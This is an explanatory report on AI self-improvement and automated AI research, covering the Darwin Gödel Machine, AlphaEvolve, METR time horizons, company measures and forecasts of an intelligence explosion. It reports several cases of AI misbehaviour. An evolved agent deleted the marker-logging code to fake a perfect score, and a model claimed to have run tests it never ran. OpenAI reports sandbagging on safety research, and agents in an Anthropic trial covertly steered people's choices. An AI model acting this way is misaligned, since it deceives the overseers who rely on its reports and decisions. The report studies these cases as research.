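Making advanced chips depends on people at almost every stage. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from specialist suppliers in many countries, and ASML's technicians spend months installing it and then maintain it for years. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. Its engineers there depend on very pure chemicals and on experience that the company has never fully written down.

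Machines already do a lot of the work inside these factories, such as moving silicon wafers from one step to the next, and people rarely touch the wafers. But people still build the factories, repair the equipment, drive the lorries and mine the raw materials. They also keep the electricity grid running, which needs heavy transformers that can take years to replace. An AI with robots that could do most of these jobs would still depend on people for the rest.

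An AI could pay these workers, as companies do now, instead of replacing them, and many might not know or care who their employer was. Its dependence on human workers therefore protects people much better against extinction than against losing control. An AI that needed chip engineers would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers and doctors they depend on, but it would have no similar reason to let them decide how the world is run.

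## Can an AI system rewrite and improve itself?

A copied model is exactly as capable as the original, and it becomes more capable only if a person or the AI system itself changes it. Self-modification ranges from an agent rewording its own instructions, which present systems do routinely, to an AI training its own replacement, which nobody has shown a system doing without human help.

### What a system can change

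An agent built on a language model has two main parts, the model's weights and the ordinary code around the model, which researchers call the scaffold. The scaffold determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. Editing the scaffold can take seconds, but changing the weights requires further training of the model.

| What changes | Example | What checks the change |
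|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | GEPA rewrites a model's instructions after seeing how earlier attempts went | Scores on sample tasks |
| The agent's code | The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the scaffold around a fixed model | Programming tests |
| Training data and training code | AlphaEvolve speeds up code that Google uses to train its Gemini models | Running time and correctness |
| Weights | AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself | The rules of the game |
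| The design of a successor | AI does parts of the work, with people in charge | Tests and human judgement |

An improvement at one of these levels may not last or lead to others. A model that criticises its own essay and writes a better draft is no better at writing the next essay. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from improving a part the agent will reuse, and from improving whatever produces the improvements. STOP, a program for improving other programs, does the last of these on a small scale. Its developers ran it on its own code without changing the language model.

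### The Gödel machine

The strictest check on a change is a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, which is a rule that scores how well things go for it. One part of the program works on the task while another part searches for a proof that

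expected utility if it switches to the new code now > expected utility if it keeps the old code.

The old code would keep searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore establishes that the new code is better than the old code and that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. The machine can rewrite any part of itself in this way, including the part that searches for proofs. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one.

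This rule would keep the machine pursuing its original goal, even if that goal was bad. Schmidhuber notes that if the machine earned the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

The machine could easily prove that some changes are worthwhile. If it will use a subroutine for years, for example, doubling the subroutine's speed is clearly worth the moment it takes to change the code. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to skip some changes that would have worked. It would also miss changes whose proofs were too long to find in time.

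The bigger obstacle in practice is the formal description. Proving that a new tool would help a coding agent would require axioms for how a model with billions of weights will respond to the tool on tasks it hasn't yet been given. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool that suits one project may confuse the agent on another. People usually learn this by trying the tool.

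### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their system begins with a single coding agent, made of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
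3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent with a high score is more likely to become a parent, and one that already has many working children is less likely. If *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is its number of working children, its weight in the draw is

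*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This is useful because some changes improve performance only after later changes build on them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

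After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The first agent had solved 20%. The best human-designed open-source agent that others had checked solved 51% of the same sample. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible but unremarkable. For example, the editing tool could now replace a few words instead of a whole file, and the agent tried again if its first attempt had changed only the tests.

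Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-modification mattered by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes to its descendants. That version's gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the better coders were also better at improving agents. But the full version cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the comparison run cost about $10,000, so some of the full version's advantage may have come from spending more.

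The highest score among many agents is partly due to luck. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 40% and each tried 60 tasks, the best score would be about 55% by chance alone. Luck probably also raised the winning agent's score on Polyglot, where it solved 38% of the 50 tasks the system used to compare agents but only 30.7% of the full set.

The improvement was real all the same, because the new code also helped models that had played no part in the SWE-bench search.

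| Model running the agent | First agent's code | Best agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the model in the search) | 20% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

The improvement transferred less evenly between tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the first agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 percentage points above the first agent's score.

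The system couldn't change the weights of its models or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues say that such an agent could in principle rewrite its own training code and produce a new model, but they left this for later work because training a model takes so much computing power.

### An agent that cheated

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a different problem. When given a very long record of earlier steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes falsely reported using its tools. It would write that it had run the tests and that they had all passed, when it had run nothing.

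The researchers asked the system to evolve agents that didn't invent tool results. Their scoring code inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes, because it had removed the code that recorded the markers. The model still invented results, but the scoring code could no longer detect it.

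The instructions had told the agents to leave the markers alone. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the functions that checked for the markers, and they report that agents cheated more often when these functions were visible. They caught this case because they could read the changes. A person can review a few lines of code, but reviewing thousands of changes, or a change to the weights, would be much harder.

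A test can also miss harm unrelated to cheating. If an edit removed a safeguard without affecting the agent's programming score, the agent would stay in the archive and could pass the edit on to its descendants. The Gödel machine would check every rewrite against its original goal, but the Darwin Gödel Machine uses only a test score. Zhang and colleagues warn that misalignment could grow over many generations in this way, though they found no malicious behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments.

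### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves other programs instead of its own scaffold. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores it. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt and has Gemini models write altered versions, using a fast model for many ideas and a stronger one for fewer, better ideas. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the system stores the results in a database that it uses to build the next prompt.

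Google says AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google also says AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in the training of Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up the training of its own underlying model.

AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of one operation shortened training by only 1%. If the operation now runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19% less time, so it must have originally taken up about 5% of training time. Even eliminating that time would have shortened training by only about 5%. Larger savings require many improvements to different parts of the process.

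A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for which data a computer should keep ready for quick access in two days, a task that had taken people months. All these figures come from Google, which has an interest in the product's success.

AlphaEvolve still needed a good deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system spent many months working out which goals and scores would lead it to valid solutions. It is most useful where a computer can score an answer automatically, and a person usually has to write the scoring program.

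### Newer systems

Since the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers have made more of the scaffold editable and improved how such systems search for better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several examples. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may lead to excellent ones. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), AIDE² rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research and keeps the versions that do better research on a fixed budget.

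"Recursive self-improvement" has become a popular label. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) lists at least ten papers on self-improving systems from July to September 2026, most with "recursive" in their titles. The label covers everything from giving an agent better memory to changing how it searches for improvements.

These well-known agents mostly improve the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that any fixed set of weights limits the results a scaffold can achieve. The results from the Darwin Gödel Machine fit this assumption, since the same code solved 33% of tasks with one model and 59.5% with another. But nobody knows how high the limit is for a given model. A system that can write itself new tools may keep improving for a long time, so fixed weights don't guarantee that its abilities will stay predictable.

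### Training on its own output

To get past such a ceiling, a system would have to change its weights. AlphaZero did this in 2017 by playing against itself and learning from the results. The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, so it did not need a human to judge its games.

Language models can learn in a similar way from problems with checkable answers. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each maths problem in a set on any one attempt. If it tries each problem 16 times, it will solve about 97% of them at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁶). A computer can discard the wrong answers and train the model on the right ones, which should make it more likely to succeed at the first attempt. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already help create better training data for the next generation of models in ways like this. People still choose the problems and run the training.

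Without a check, training on its own output can make a model worse. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces that rate. If it writes 1,000 documents to train a successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The successor would then have no information about the disease, and later generations couldn't recover it from the successor's writing. Errors can also build up, because each generation learns its predecessor's mistakes as facts. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping human-written documents in the mix or by filtering out the model's bad documents, but filtering requires a way to tell good documents from bad ones.

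### The verification problem

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification". A computer can time a program or check a formal proof. It is much harder to check whether a research idea is promising or a new training method will still work on a model 100 times larger.

An imperfect test becomes less useful as a system improves. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 would help. Its test passes 80% of the helpful changes and, by mistake, 10% of the others. The system will accept 40 good changes and 95 useless or harmful ones, so about 30% of the accepted changes are good. Once the system has used up the easy improvements, perhaps only 10 in 1,000 would help. The same test would pass 8 good changes and 99 others, so only about 7% would be good. To keep improving, the system needs either better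 proposals or a better test.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, but didn't test AlphaEvolve itself. Each run had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting one. Most of the effort went into dead-end branches. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of change was adjusting a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

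Higher scores didn't always mean better programs. When the researchers rescored some of the programming-contest solutions on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their gains on the visible tests didn't carry over. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its visible score had gone up.

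These systems ran for only 100 rounds on small problems, so a longer search with a stronger model might not stall in the same places. But a more capable model may also be better at finding flaws in the test, so building a test it can't cheat could become harder as it improves.

### What would count as building a successor?

A convincing demonstration of self-improvement would give an AI model computing power and a broad instruction to produce a better version of itself. The AI would choose what to try, write the training code, collect or generate the data, run the training, fix whatever broke and decide when the new model was good enough. People could supply the electricity and chips, but they couldn't contribute ideas when the project got stuck.

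People would then need to test the new model on tasks that the old one had never seen and couldn't edit. They would also need to compare it with a model trained by existing methods with the same amount of computing, since more computing usually produces a better model anyway. Finally, the new model would have to build a better successor. If the improvement stopped after one generation, the original AI would have done impressive research, but it wouldn't have started a process that could continue without people.

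No system described here meets this standard. People choose which parts of the training process AlphaEvolve improves, and the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't train models. The next section covers the measures AI companies publish of how much of their research AI now does.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that such partial successes will lead to a system that can improve itself. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he compares them to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of a cell's components but have not got these to sustain one another as a living thing. He also asks what score could have guided a machine to invent calculus or the theory of evolution, and expects the major new ideas in AI to keep coming from people.

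Klainerman's question is hard to answer for anyone who expects AI to make conceptual breakthroughs by raising a score, but AI may be able to improve a great deal without them. Genewein and colleagues note that the past decade's gains in the efficiency of AI software came largely from many small changes. AlphaEvolve is already good at searching for small, measurable changes, so AI could take over much of the work of improving AI even if Klainerman is right about conceptual breakthroughs.

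## How much AI research can machines do?

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). In May, Anthropic had put the share at over 80%. But AI research also involves choosing a question, designing an experiment that could answer it, running the experiment, interpreting the results and deciding what to pursue next. AI does some of these tasks well and others badly.

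### The parts of a research project

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a framework from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The percentages in the table are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help. Most come from OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The figure for training environments comes from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

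| Part of the work | What AI does now |
|---|---|
| Choosing questions | People set the priorities, and agents rarely do high-level planning |
| Designing experiments | Agents can sometimes design a whole series once a person has set the goal |
| Writing code | 43% for research infrastructure, 29% for environments to train and test models, 25% for software that runs finished models |
| Running experiments | 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them |
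| Interpreting results | 58% for analysis |
| Deciding what to pursue | People approve large training runs and releases |

Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, while OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of these coding tasks alone. The two companies use different models, but the figures also measure different things. If a researcher corrects an agent five times before its program works, the agent has still written the code, but it hasn't completed the task unaided.

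AI's part in designing research is growing. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had contributed key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

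People may have less influence over the final decisions than their job titles imply. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of participants' choices matched the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some participants would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than that figure suggests. But a manager who approves an experiment after reading only an agent's summary has let the agent make part of the decision.

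### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, an evaluation group. METR times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, mostly programming, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length here means human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

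The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These imply that *k* is about 0.58, so the model should complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of forty-hour ones. Even with a horizon of almost five hours, it would fail about half of five-hour tasks and about one in five tasks that take a person half an hour.

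The 50% horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the measure, with more tasks, in which the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

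The newest values are unreliable because the models are almost too capable for the test to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warns there that it can't measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

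Suppose, for example, that the estimate depends on six tasks that each take people 16 hours, and *k* is 0.58 as before. A model that solves three of them has a horizon of 16 hours. If it solves four, its horizon is about 52 hours, and if it solves five, about 250 hours. Two more successes would raise the estimate from two days' work to about six weeks' work. METR could fix this by adding more long tasks, but it would have to pay people to spend days or weeks on each one.

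Even a perfect measurement of this kind would leave out much of what researchers do. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a known way to score the answer, while researchers often have to notice partway through a project that they are asking the wrong question.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set a year earlier. Help Net Security describes the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

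Agents working "under human direction" often need help. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they had completed successfully in the previous six months. OpenAI's November update gives the share of tasks that agents complete alone.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
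|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in the tasks researchers give their agents. Suppose agents always complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones. If routine tasks rise from 26% to 72% of the total, the success rate doubles from 23% to 46% even though the agents are no better. But researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder work, in which case the true improvement is larger than the table shows. OpenAI could measure how much the agents themselves have improved by giving new agents the tasks it gave the old ones in March.

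In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data as showing no progress on real research tasks from inside the company. The November figures weaken that reading, but they aren't conclusive because the tasks changed.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. By October they ran 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher each day, up from 3.1 in mid-August, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

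These figures show how much the agents are worth to their users, but not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full day to the total.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a six-level scale, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL3, "AI collaborates", Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, "AI leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and 26% was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic found no category of work at AL5.

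Claude models did the rating, so errors in how they judge AI's contribution would affect the result. If the rater recognised 80% of the tasks Claude led but mislabelled 20% of the others as Claude-led, a true share of 10% would come out as 26%. Errors that large would also have inflated the February figure, which was under 1%. So if Anthropic used the same rater both times, the rise is probably real even if the exact share is wrong. Human experts could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

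Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a piece of code for training AI. The speed-up has risen from about 3 times with an older Claude model to about 52 times with a newer one. This is impressive engineering, but the model can find out immediately whether a change worked because a computer can time the code. Making one part of a process much faster may also hardly shorten the whole, as with AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training.

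The same limit applies to writing code. A reader commenting on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case in which coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects. If people write eight times as much code, they must be using it differently, for example to try ideas they would previously have rejected as not worth the effort. Those extra experiments may be useful, but probably less so than the ones people would have run anyway.

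Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If Claude didn't need those responses, sessions would take about a fifth as long, so the company has a strong reason to let Claude make more decisions, whether or not its judgement is good enough.

### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

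In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said it might already have passed that point. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

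Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined unpublished results at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

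The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's score on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the factor was 1.4. OpenAI's own version of such an index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 1.17 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for the leading models since late 2024.

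So the doubling may be specific to Anthropic, or Anthropic may have started from an unusually slow period, which METR considers possible. In addition, the index includes only tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly on other tasks.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes two years of progress at the old pace every year, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and contributed little entirely on its own.

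Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defends the cuts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

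METR gives far less weight to employees' estimates of their own speed. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

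Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon cross its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks those models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Two rejected papers

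Company figures mostly describe work that people have divided into manageable tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test by a team based at Princeton University of whether AI could carry out an entire research project. The team chose two unpublished AI papers so that no model could have seen the results. They asked the papers' authors for their main research questions, then gave AI agents these questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days to produce a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' work.

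In a study published in July 2026, reviewers rejected both papers produced by AI agents. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it.

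The agents could also detect many of their own mistakes. The AI tools they used to review their drafts raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same unpromising work.

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper 60% of the time, reviewers would still reject both about one time in six. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The best evidence is in the records of the agents' work. The team studied these for more than a hundred hours and found particular failures of judgement that a biased reviewer couldn't have caused. Still, the companies have released several stronger models since July, and nobody has reported repeating the test with them.

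### What AI researchers still lack

Research judgement is the clearest gap. A good researcher can often tell which of ten ideas deserves a month of work, and whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was bad. OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents lack this "research taste". In March 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said AI could finish in a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week of coding, but that he wouldn't let it design a whole complex system (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*). This gap may be closing. One OpenAI researcher still expected to have better ideas than the models but had no confidence that this would last.

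Long projects also require much more reliability than short ones. Suppose a month's project consists of 40 half-day tasks, all of which have to go right. An agent that succeeds at each task 90% of the time has a 1.5% chance of completing the project without a mistake, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 67% chance. But agents can repair their mistakes, so noticing a mistake may matter more than avoiding it. The agents in the Princeton study often noticed their mistakes but didn't repair them.

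An automated researcher would also have to report its results honestly. TechRadar notes that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take people a long time to correct. Some are ordinary mistakes, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers caught a model claiming to have run tests that it never ran. One of OpenAI's reports on misbehaviour by its own agents concerns covert underperformance on safety research. A false result is especially harmful in a long project because later experiments may depend on it. People are unlikely to find many of these errors by reading the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what agents do at the leading companies.

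All three problems are worse when no computer can score the answer. Developers have no automatic way to reward a model for choosing an important question, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right, and experts may disagree even then. Developers could train models on experts' opinions, but the models might then learn to propose ideas that sound good to experts. The hardest test of an AI's judgement would be to let it choose research projects and compare their results, months later, with those of projects that people chose.

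### When might AI research be fully automated?

People who follow AI companies closely have recently given very early dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, said in the title of its forecast that an intelligence explosion (rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI improving AI) looks likely in 2027 after all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is one of the few to give probabilities. The table compares these forecasts with OpenAI's target and two surveys described earlier.

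| Source | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Todd | autumn 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | mid-2027 |
| Todd | autumn 2026 | Research is close to fully automated | plausibly end of 2027 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | about 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
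| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 (50% chance) |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| LEAP superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (median) |

Extrapolations like Todd's depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. If its share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, though people would still be supervising. If the share follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it could reach 92% by February 2027. It could also stall at 60% if the remaining work depends on judgement that the models lack. Two measurements are too few to tell which of these is most likely.

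OpenAI has changed what its March 2028 target means. In autumn 2025, the company wanted an AI that could do research on its own by that date. In June 2026, its leaders expected only that AI would do "a significant fraction" of the research by March 2028, working with the company's researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In September, OpenAI again described its goal as an automated AI researcher, but said it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely. OpenAI could therefore announce success in March 2028 while people still make most of the important decisions.

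Clark's forecast is easier to test because it rules out human involvement. But he gives about a 40% chance that AI won't have built its own successor by the end of 2028, so if it hasn't by then, that wouldn't show he was wrong.

The surveys give much later dates partly because they ask about a wider range of work. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI requires outperforming a top professional in every occupation that is mainly mental work, while an AI that does AI research needs to be good at only one. The AI Impacts answers are also almost two years old. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Someone who agreed with both Clark and the median LEAP expert would have to believe that, after learning to build its own successors, AI would probably take another twenty years to master law, accounting and the other office professions.

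## Would AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

The AI Futures Project's forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 builds on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that this machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

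Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a machine needs a year for its first improvement, and every improvement makes it work 10% faster. If each new improvement takes 5% more work than the one before, the time between improvements shrinks. If each takes 20% more work, that time grows by about 9% with every improvement, and the eleventh takes 2.4 years. AI keeps improving AI in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the machine's speed grows faster than the work each improvement takes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good and adds that the process could also stall if it lacks something else it needs, such as computing power.

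### The growth model

Several recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given amount of computing can do. Its growth rate is the percentage it rises each year. *R* is research effort, which for a human team is roughly the number of researchers. The constant *c* sets the starting speed.

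The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At *λ* = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At *λ* = 0.6, it raises the rate by only 52%, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 0.5, the same team's growth rate falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

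A fixed human team therefore makes slower and slower progress. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), and it increases over time if *λ* is greater than *β*. Researchers usually express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

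The table shows what happens when *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times.

| *λ* | *r* | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% less time than the last | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | as long as the last | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
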